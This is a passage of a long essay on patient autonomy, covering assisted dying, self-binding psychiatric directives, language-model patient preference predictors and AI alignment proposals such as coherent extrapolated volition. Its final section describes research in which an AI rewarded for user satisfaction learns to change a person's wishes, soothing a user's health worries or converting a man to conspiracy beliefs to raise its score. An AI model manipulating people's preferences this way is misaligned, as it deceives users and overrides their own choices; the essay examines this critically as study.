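The same question came up in England and Wales, although the bill there was for people who were dying. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults with less than six months to live ask for help to die, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The House of Commons passed it in June 2025. Opponents in the House of Lords proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026, according to Associated Press' *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026). The Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026. Pylas reports that the Royal College of Psychiatrists had complained that too many questions about protecting people with mental illness were unanswered.

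The bill stated that nobody would count as terminally ill only because of a mental disorder. Critics replied that a starving patient also has physical complications, such as a failing heart or liver, and that a doctor might count those as a terminal illness. They could cite *Assisted Death in Eating Disorders* (Chelsea Roff and Catherine Cook-Cottone, 2024), which found reports from other countries of at least 60 people with eating disorders who had died with medical assistance since 2012. Some of these patients lived in places where the law required a terminal illness.

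Supporters of the bill thought its other conditions would keep such patients out. An illness had to be progressive and irreversible, and food can reverse much of the damage that starvation does. In June 2025 MPs also accepted an amendment from Naz Shah, under which a person could not qualify solely by choosing to stop eating or drinking. This would have excluded a patient who starved herself to become eligible. It was less clear that the amendment would exclude a woman whose organs were failing after 20 years of anorexia, since her doctors might say the damage was now permanent or that she had never freely chosen to stop eating.

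The bill also required capacity, as defined by the test in the Mental Capacity Act. Most of the patients in the English force-feeding cases would have failed that test. But judges have applied it to eating disorders in very different ways, as the rulings on Beatrice and Q showed. Two doctors and a panel would have had to choose between those approaches. If they had followed Hayden J, who upheld Q's refusal, a patient with an eating disorder might have met the capacity condition.

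## Self-binding directives: letting the patient choose in advance

In a *self-binding directive*, a patient who is well asks for treatment during a later episode of illness, even if she refuses it then. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke et al., 2022) describes this as consenting in advance to involuntary admission and treatment. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

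E signed advance decisions to refuse treatment, whereas a self-binding directive is a request for it. It mainly suits people with bipolar disorder or recurrent psychosis, who may be well for long periods between episodes and often know from experience what the next one will be like.

### What a directive contains

The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, list what a Dutch patient has to put in writing. Marieke, an invented physiotherapist of 41, has bipolar disorder and spent her savings on the lease of a restaurant the last time she was manic. Her directive might look like this:

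| Subject | What Marieke writes |
|---|---|
| When it takes effect | I have slept less than four hours on three nights in a row and stopped taking lithium |
| Care she asks for | Admission, and olanzapine from the first day |
| Care she refuses | Haloperidol, and the hospital where her former colleagues work |
| Longest stay | Three weeks |
| When it lapses | Two years after she signs |
| Contact person | Her sister |

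The law does not require the refusals, but Dutch patients do use directives to rule out particular drugs or hospitals. Someone must also assess Marieke's capacity when she writes the document, which nobody had fully done for E.

Eighteen months later, Marieke has slept three hours a night since Sunday and thrown away her lithium. She says she has never felt better. Her sister phones the psychiatrist, who asks for the directive to take effect. A second, independent psychiatrist must review the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment.

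According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, without a directive a judge would need to find that her disorder created a risk of harm and that there was no voluntary way to reduce it. A few sleepless nights might not meet that standard. A patient quoted in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) valued the directive because doctors could not otherwise have stepped in before the illness became dangerous.

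### Who decides which wishes count

In most of the earlier cases, a doctor, judge or relative decided which of the patient's wishes were really hers. The experiments on the true self suggest that people making this decision tend to pick the wishes they themselves approve of. Marieke has made the choice herself, so her psychiatrist doesn't need a theory of authenticity to know which of her states she wants her care to follow. Her request is also better evidence than approval given after treatment, because the coming treatment can't have caused it, although earlier treatment may have.

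Other people still have to judge whether she was well when she signed and whether the situation she described has arisen. These questions are narrower but can be difficult. The patient quoted by van Melle and colleagues had written that "a bit of excitement is still okay", and found it hard to say where ordinary excitement ended and illness began.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons 565 of them gave.

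Of these 565 people, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour. Nearly nine in ten of the supporters said illness distorted their thinking, while only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as making sure they got treatment. One supporter had already given staff permission to detain them and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document. Forty per cent thought that what they wanted during an episode was valid, and the same proportion feared for their rights or self-respect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another did not want treatment for mania, which made them "happy, productive" and able to move their life on in ways they could not in hospital. This person was presumably not manic when filling in the questionnaire, so their view is hard to dismiss as a symptom.

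The survey may overstate support for self-binding. The response rate was under 6 per cent, and people interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The question was whether staff should respect an advance care plan that the person no longer agreed with, and it did not mention force. Someone could have said yes while thinking of a plan to stay out of hospital. One opponent read it this way and objected that a person who had asked to stay at home might need to be in hospital. Gergel and colleagues left out 56 answers because they could not tell whether the respondent had understood the idea, but they could not check this for people who gave no reasons.

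But many of the supporters knew what they were agreeing to, as 36 per cent of them had been detained, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who had had compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. It also found that 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 per cent had not done so.

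### Directives in Dutch practice

Few Dutch patients use these directives. According to the Dutch health ministry's monitoring report, *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024), prosecutors registered 250 new ones in 2023. Courts made 15,655 decisions on compulsory care orders that year, but only about three a month were based on a directive.

van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The expert said that simply having a directive gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. A psychologist described a woman who had asked for medication as soon as possible, because waiting could double the length of her stay.

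Other directives failed when patients needed them. One woman had also asked for immediate medication, but she went without it for a week because her outpatient team was slow to tell the ward about the document. Another patient's sister warned staff that the patient was relapsing. They replied that she had seemed fine the day before, but within weeks it was clear the sister was right. A man had asked for biperiden to treat his psychosis, although doctors use it mainly for the side effects of antipsychotics. When his doctors didn't give it to him, he concluded they were ignoring his wishes on purpose.

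Courts could also be too slow. A nurse practitioner recalled a patient whom everyone, including the court, agreed should have treatment at once, but the order took longer than the three days it should have taken at most. Van Melle and colleagues recommend letting the patient's psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together. A judge would then hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. That would help Marieke, but it would leave less time to find out whether she had changed her mind. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) had already argued that too many detailed rules would threaten patients' empowerment.

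Nobody in these interviews raised the more basic objections found in the ethics literature, such as that a directive leaves no room for a change of mind. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these objections therefore do not apply in practice. This goes too far, because they interviewed only people who had a directive or worked with directives, and they acknowledge that such people are likely to be in favour. Some of the British opponents did object that a directive would stop them from changing their minds.

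### A trial of advance directives

The best evidence that planning ahead reduces compulsion comes from a French trial of psychiatric advance directives in general. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports on 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had previously been hospitalised involuntarily. The researchers randomly assigned half to write a directive with help from a peer worker. This group had significantly fewer compulsory admissions afterwards than the control group.

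According to the trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, participants wrote down a crisis plan and their wishes in case they lost capacity. The researchers also invited them to name a healthcare agent and share the document with their psychiatrist. The trial cannot separate the effect of the document from that of the peer worker's support, and it did not test whether patients benefit from binding themselves.

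The number of compulsory admissions would also be a poor measure of whether a self-binding directive works. Marieke wants early compulsory admission if she is relapsing and refuses help, so an admission could mean that her directive has worked. More useful measures would be how long she stayed in hospital, what she lost before treatment began, and whether she renewed the directive afterwards.

### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

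The Mental Health Act 2025 introduces *advance choice documents*, in which patients can record the care they would want in a future episode. The British Institute of Human Rights' *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025* explains that NHS England and the integrated care boards, which plan local services, will have to provide information about these documents and help people create them. Welsh health boards will have a similar duty, and must consider the particular benefits of making a document within a year of leaving hospital.

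These duties are not yet in force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the sections that started in February 2026, which mainly concern prisoners and conditional discharge. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* lists two more that started in April, on human rights in private care and the reporting of incidents. Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act 2025* says the government plans to phase in the main changes over ten years.

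A patient could use an advance choice document to ask for early compulsory treatment. The duty to help her write it would not oblige anyone to detain her, and her doctors would still need legal grounds to do so. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), the new grounds include tests of whether harm may be caused and how likely it is. A patient like Marieke in England or Wales might therefore have to wait until she was more seriously ill than she had wanted.

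### Why should an earlier self rule a later one?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks for it. Parfit thought that the psychological ties between different periods of a life can vary in strength, and that the wife might come to see her middle-aged husband as a different self. She might then feel that only the young man could release her from the promise. But if the two are different selves, it is hard to see what right the young man had to bind the older one.

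Marieke's case differs from the Russian's because her mania will probably end within weeks or months, while his ideals may never return. When she comes home from hospital, she will have much the same values as when she signed the directive, and she will have to live with any debts. When she is well, she can remember both states and compare them, but when she is manic she may be unable to take her savings or her marriage seriously. That seems a better reason to give her earlier wishes authority than the fact that she expressed them first.

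This reason depends on whether she can still weigh the decision when the directive takes effect. If she lacks capacity, someone else has to decide for her anyway, and the directive is excellent evidence of what she would want. If she still has capacity, her doctors would be overriding a competent refusal because of a decision she made 18 months earlier. Treatment does the most good early, when she is also most likely to have capacity. Most respondents to the British survey seem to have assumed that capacity would already be gone. A directive that takes effect only after she loses capacity is easier to justify, but it may come too late to save her money.

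Dutch law also gives the earlier self authority mainly when she agrees with her doctors. Marieke can bind herself to accept psychiatric treatment, but according to Gloeckler and colleagues, doctors can override an advance refusal if she meets the criteria for compulsory care. In Germany, an advance refusal has the same force in psychiatry as in the rest of medicine. If directives are meant to let patients choose which of their states should govern, there must be a further justification for respecting requests more than refusals, as Dutch law does. Preventing harm is an obvious one, but it has little to do with which wishes are authentic.

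### Pressure to sign

A patient may sign a directive because someone else wants her to. Marieke's sister might offer to pay her rent only if she signs, or a psychiatrist might hint that signing would help her get out of hospital. One person in the British survey was afraid of committing themselves "forever" because their family was very controlling. Only four people raised undue influence as a worry, but people under that kind of pressure may be less likely to answer a charity's questionnaire.

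Involving both a relative and a professional can help, because each can monitor the other. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about doing this for a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner had no such disability. This safeguard would be weaker if the relative and the psychiatrist both wanted her to accept treatment. An independent adviser could see her alone and ask what would happen if she didn't sign the directive.

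### Anorexia, depression and addiction

Davidson and Birmingham proposed Ulysses agreements for anorexia in 2003. One advantage of using them for anorexia is that falling weight is easier to measure than rising excitement. By her father's account, FF's GP turned her away. She would have had a stronger case if she had already named a weight at which she wanted treatment, though a directive could not have created a place for her in a clinic.

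But someone who has regained weight may still fear gaining more. She might choose a dangerously low weight as the trigger for treatment because of the same fear that would later lead her to refuse food. Her psychiatrist would then have to decide whether the directive itself came from the illness, the sort of judgement it was meant to avoid. Patricia, who fell ill as a child, had no earlier well period in which to write a directive.

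Depression varies in the same way. One person in the British survey wanted to die during depressive episodes but not between them, so a directive could record what they wanted when well. A directive would be of little use to someone like Zoraya ter Beek, whose wish to die was stable for years.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argued in *Making a Clean Break* (2008) that Ulysses contracts for addiction need not favour a person's past wishes over his present ones. Holding him to the contract may serve concerns he still has, even while he asks to be released from it. A man who wants heroin tonight may still want to keep his job. But if he signs in the morning, ashamed of the night before, nobody can be sure his view is settled. A clinic could ask him to confirm the agreement a few weeks later, before it becomes binding. He should also ask for methadone or buprenorphine in the agreement, because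 of the risk of overdose after a stay without them.

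## Software that predicts what a patient would choose

Most people never write an advance directive. If one of them falls into a coma, relatives usually have to guess what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have proposed software that might predict this more accurately. It would act on values the patient had not stated for that situation, but researchers can at least measure how often its predictions match what people say they want.

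### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their review from the year before, which covered 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of a patient and a relative or other surrogate. A typical study asked the patient whether doctors should try to restart her heart in a situation such as a long coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogate to predict her answer. Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

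Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent for surrogates, with a range from 33 to 100. In one of its studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes with her were considerably more accurate, so these conversations may sometimes help after all.

These percentages can overstate how well someone predicts individual patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, 96 per cent of surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing yes every time would have been more accurate. The study reported a kappa of 0.18 for this question, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The surrogates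 could hardly pick out the few patients who did not want the drug.

### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and his colleagues also built a simple predictor. It assumed that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. They took this rule from surveys of Americans in general, so it used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. The surrogates probably did better here than in the full review because many of these scenarios were easy.

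In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller version, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would first survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. When a patient lost capacity, a statistical model would compare her characteristics with theirs and estimate how likely she was to want a given treatment. Her relatives could then consider that estimate.

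Critics objected that such a prediction is not based on anything the patient thought. Perhaps 90 per cent of educated women of a patient's age and religion would refuse antibiotics in advanced dementia. She might be one of the other 10 per cent, and even if she isn't, her age is probably not why she would refuse.

### Training a model on one patient's words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by using material from the patient herself. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman left in a vegetative state by a cardiac arrest. She wrote no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

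Developers would begin by collecting text by or about S, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. They might add her browsing and shopping histories. If S had planned ahead, she could also have answered questions about hypothetical treatments, or played a game that made her trade one value off against another. Ideally, S would have given permission for all this, and developers should leave out anything she had asked them to exclude, such as old posts that no longer reflected her views.

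Developers would then *fine-tune* a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller collection, here the material about S, so that its output resembles that material. They could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on the records more often.

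The family could then ask the model whether S would want the feeding, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her relatives involved in the decision. Earp and his colleagues intend the answer as one piece of evidence. Relatives with legal authority would decide how to use that evidence, at least at first.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues published a long reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The team's own prototype was still unfinished then, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

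The best medical test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, though even the best was right only 70.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is fair because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. But the study covers only one hypothetical decision, and the models learned from survey answers rather than emails or diaries.

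In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old language model. They created 50 artificial patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. Each artificial patient made 48 choices between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. These results may not apply to unusual patients. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a conference abstract, says that GPT-4 is about 70 per cent accurate when patients' preferences are much alike, but that it is unclear whether such models can predict choices that differ from person to person.

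*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that large language models are the right tool for predicting a patient's choices. It tested whether they could learn an individual's moral preferences from 20 of that person's decisions, and the examples hardly helped. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 per cent in another, so the examples did contain enough information. The study gave the language models the examples only as part of their instructions, and fine-tuning might have worked better.

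Two higher accuracy figures need care. Earp and his colleagues cite a study of 1,052 people in which language models, working from two-hour interviews, reproduced survey answers with an accuracy of "about 85%". That figure is relative to how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If a person gives the same answer four times out of five, the model would match about 68 per cent of her answers. The questions were also not about medical treatment. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size and no comparison with relatives. Unlike the 2024 proposal, this system has people respond to scenarios and shows them which values led to each suggestion, so a person who is still well could correct it.

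### Does a good prediction justify treatment?

Even a perfect prediction that S would agree to tube feeding is not her agreement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would decide if she could, and a moral claim, that other people should act on the answer. Better software helps only with the factual question. Defenders of the software can reply that a husband's guess isn't consent either, and that someone has to decide for S. They can also ask people in advance. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, report a survey in which 78.9 per cent of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. People who say this have accepted the use of a predictor, but they haven't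 agreed to every treatment it might lead to.

The reply works only for patients who cannot speak for themselves. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, inferred preferences must not replace a patient's current account when she can take part in the decision.

Critics also worry that the model will supply reasons the patient never had, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation for any answer. Earp and his colleagues reply that people can check the explanation. If the model cites an email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke, his family can read the email and judge how much it matters. They add that relatives often know what someone wants without knowing why, and nobody thinks this makes their evidence useless.

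Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if such an email exists, the family should read it, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and whether the writer was joking. If no such email exists, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training while sounding like the patient. She proposes software that searches the patient's records and shows relatives exact quotes for and against a treatment, with dates and sources.

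Her argument is strong when one clear statement would settle the matter, but she seems to overlook patients who left many small clues, such as how they spoke about a grandmother's care home, which operations they put off and how they coped with a broken leg. A model might combine these clues better than a tired family could, but this needs testing, and no results so far show it.

The general training also matters because language models have their own biases. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared the advice of several models on a heart case and a cancer case. GPT-5.2's recommendations scored 4.0 and 3.0 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2.0 on both. Telling the models what the patient valued changed their advice. But if S left little evidence of her values, the answer her family received might depend on which company's model the hospital had bought. Her own data could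 be skewed too, since people often post the version of their lives they want others to see. Earp and his colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they fill in advance directives, and that developers can use interviews or questionnaires instead of posts.

Relatives might also defer to the software. A grieving husband may find it hard to argue with a confident answer that sounds something like his wife. Earp and his colleagues would have the software show how uncertain its prediction is, and would let families decline to use it unless the patient had wanted it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, but they wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would cite it to deny expensive care. The prediction will correct fewer of the relatives' mistakes if they can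 ignore it, but if they follow it and treatment stops, nobody will ever find out whether it was wrong.

### Predicting the wishes of someone with anorexia

In their 2026 reply, Earp and his colleagues say that the predictor should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than whatever she would actually choose. For example, doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious man only because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse it.

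This creates a problem for the tests, which compare predictions with what people say they would choose. If the man says he would refuse the drip and the model predicts that he would accept it, the test scores the prediction as an error, although the model has done what its designers want. The man might well agree that his fear is a nuisance, but someone with anorexia may defend her fear of gaining weight as part of who she is.

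Hannah, the invented 31-year-old, has had anorexia since she was 10 and refuses to go back into hospital. Suppose a judge has found that she lacks capacity, and her doctors want to know what she would choose if she had it. Using the software in her case would extend the proposal, and what follows is an inference from how the software works, not a test result.

If developers train the model on everything Hannah has written, nearly all of the text will come from her illness. Her medical records will not correct for this. *The three-legged stool of evidence-based practice in eating disorder treatment* notes that the fear of weight gain can lead patients to reject meal planning and weight restoration, and to prefer drugs that may make them lose weight. The model would probably predict that Hannah would refuse, and it would probably be right about what she would say. But she is already refusing,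 and the dispute is about how much her refusal should count.

If developers leave out everything Hannah wrote while she was ill, they have only what she wrote before she was 10. They could instead train the model on the parts of her adult writing that seem to be really hers, but someone would first have to decide which parts those are. Her psychiatrist might remove every passage about food and weight, while a friend might remove only what she wrote when she was close to collapse. The two models could make opposite predictions about hospital. Each could very accurately predict the passages its own editor had kept, so accuracy scores would not show which editor was right.

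Hannah's own instructions would not settle the question either. Earp and his colleagues would let patients exclude material that no longer reflects them. If she had kept a diary in a year when she wanted to recover, she might now ask developers to leave it out, and her doctors would suspect that the request came from the anorexia.

The doctors could also ask the model to describe Hannah without anorexia. Since her writing shows almost nothing of her without the illness, the model would have to rely on its general training, as in Marchegiani's second case. It would mostly describe a typical healthy woman of 31, who would of course want treatment. Her doctors might agree with that answer, but they would learn very little about Hannah from it.

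A predictor would do better with Owen, the depressed choirmaster, whose writing from before his illness spans decades. But developers who excluded everything he wrote after becoming ill would be assuming that the depression changed his mind.

For Hannah, Marchegiani's search tool seems more useful than a prediction. It could list what she has written about hospital, with dates, and a doctor could add her weight on each date. That would make it easier to track her views over time, as the Oxford group recommended, though people would still have to interpret any pattern. Hannah could also read the list and say which entries she still agrees with.

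## AI systems built to serve what people would want on reflection

A patient preference predictor would advise Hannah's doctors, who would still make the decision. Some AI researchers have imagined systems that would act on such predictions themselves. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human should be programmed to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected further.

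### Fred's boxes and humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where the diamond is and still hands over box A doesn't help Fred much.

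The AI would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. Strong, settled wishes would count for more than confused ones, so a determined 10 per cent of humanity might block something that 60 per cent only vaguely wanted.

In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. His reasoning resembles the argument from pathological values, but it disqualifies the desire by Fred's own standards and doesn't need a diagnosis. This test would work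 well for an anorexia patient who hates her fear of food. If Hannah is proud of her fear, the AI would have to predict whether the pride would survive reflection, and the answer might depend on whether it imagined her reflecting while starved or well fed.

Yudkowsky knew that such predictions could fail, and named three problems to measure:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
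- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

By this definition, Patricia's wishes in 2025 look muddled, because she wanted to live but could not accept the food she needed. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI faced with too much spread and muddle should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Arbuthnot J could not safely leave Patricia's case open, because she would probably have died.

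Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition for humanity as a whole. He thought the AI might set a few background rules for everyone but should not manage the details of individual lives. He also rejected starting from each person's separate volition, partly because an infant's volition might not include growing up. Applying his idea to one patient's treatment therefore extends it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the proposal further, to an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can make it pursue complicated goals.

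### An off switch but no steering wheel

Yudkowsky wanted the system to be more cautious about making things happen than about preventing them. If it predicted that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, it should not push cheesecake on people now, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the end of the essay, he doubted whether this caution should be built in from the start, since it could make the programmers' first mistakes harder to correct.

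He also considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. But he thought a judge today might wrongly veto a better future, just as an American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the project but not adjust it to get results they liked. If the first version looked bad, they might make up to three attempts in all. He refused to add a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. At some point the programmers would set the AI irrevocably in motion. After that, the main safeguard would be the extrapolation itself, since the system would replace itself or shut down if it predicted that people would want that.

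### Why should a correct prediction override what I say now?

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that Hannah would want to go into hospital if she were better informed and more reflective, but the actual Hannah says no. It isn't obvious why the hypothetical wish should override her refusal, since the more reflective Hannah doesn't exist and the actual Hannah is the one who would be in hospital.

The answer is easy in Fred's case only because he already wants the diamond, and he would say he wanted box B as soon as someone opened the boxes. When what a person would want on reflection is further from what they want now, there may be no present wish to justify the choice. Yudkowsky thought that one person helping another should not go beyond what the other would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting what others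 would want and too fond of interfering with them for their own good. He allowed for exceptions such as parents and children.

Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to very powerful machines. He imagined a genie who warns Fred that his wish is deadly. Fred tells the genie to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. This is a good reason for the genie to refuse, but it depends on the danger to Fred, and would be just as good if nobody knew what an ideal Fred would want.

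The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) questions the authority of idealized selves more generally. He imagines a version of himself who has absorbed all relevant information, which takes a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with a process that the real Carlsmith cannot understand, which it describes as a little like happiness, or abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. By assumption, he would prefer the strange process if he went through the changes that produced the being. But a novel might turn him into an egoist, or a machine might give him so much bliss that he valued nothing else, and he would approve of those changes afterwards too.

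Telling insight from brainwashing requires deciding which ways of changing a person count as improvements. Carlsmith considers letting the person's present attitudes decide, but they may conflict or be mistaken. Letting the person's idealized attitudes decide is circular, because one must already know which idealized version to ask. The facts alone don't seem to provide an answer either, since a fully informed person still has to choose between conflicting values. Many idealized versions might still agree about the worst mistakes, which Carlsmith accepts could be useful. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on torturing cats.

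He concludes that people have to create their values to some extent, and can treat their idealized selves as advisers whom they are free to ignore. This is close to the existentialist view of Tess's use of Prozac. An opponent could reply that someone who ignores a better-informed version of herself is just being stubborn. That is often true, but people who follow a doctor's advice have usually decided to trust the doctor, and predicting that Hannah would trust the AI doesn't mean she has decided to.

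Judges may still be right to override patients. Carlsmith is writing about people who can reflect and choose, whereas a starving patient may be unable to use any adviser. In that case, her incapacity and the danger she is in justify treatment, and the prediction of what she would want on reflection only helps to choose which treatment.

Yudkowsky did not claim moral authority for his system, and wrote that nobody would be obliged to change their opinions to match it. He also thought the AI should "shut up and help" without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. This might stop people from treating it as a god, but anyone it overruled would have no stated reasons to challenge. By contrast, the judgments on E and FF set out their reasons, so other people could find the weak points.

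### When the system can change what people want

So far the person's wishes have stayed the same while the AI predicts them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the AI's own actions change those wishes. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

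Alice has in effect given the assistant a self-binding directive, but without the safeguards of Dutch law. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

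They study this problem with a mathematical model in which θ is a person's state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, and R<sub>θ</sub> is the score that someone in that state would give to each action. An ordinary model of an AI's task has one scoring function, but this one has several, and the AI can affect which one the person has.

Their simplest case involves Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to. At each step, the AI can do nothing or show him conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. If there are three steps and Bob scores each one by his values at the time, showing the material every time earns −100, then +100, then +100, for a total of +100. Under this scoring, the best policy is to convert him, although he did not want that at the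 start.

The result changes if a different Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | What the best-scoring AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Converts him, if it has more than two steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone if he began with his original views, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
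| Both Bobs, neither of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Does nothing |

The second row is the most dangerous form of the "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment, because if only Bob's final opinion matters, the AI can get a perfect score by causing him to approve.

Making the AI short-sighted would prevent some manipulation, because many ways of influencing people take time to work. But it would also lead the AI to favor clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases in which a person can change their mind once, irreversibly. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead and adds up the person's score at each moment will bring about the change if the person's long-run average score would then be higher than the AI could achieve without it.

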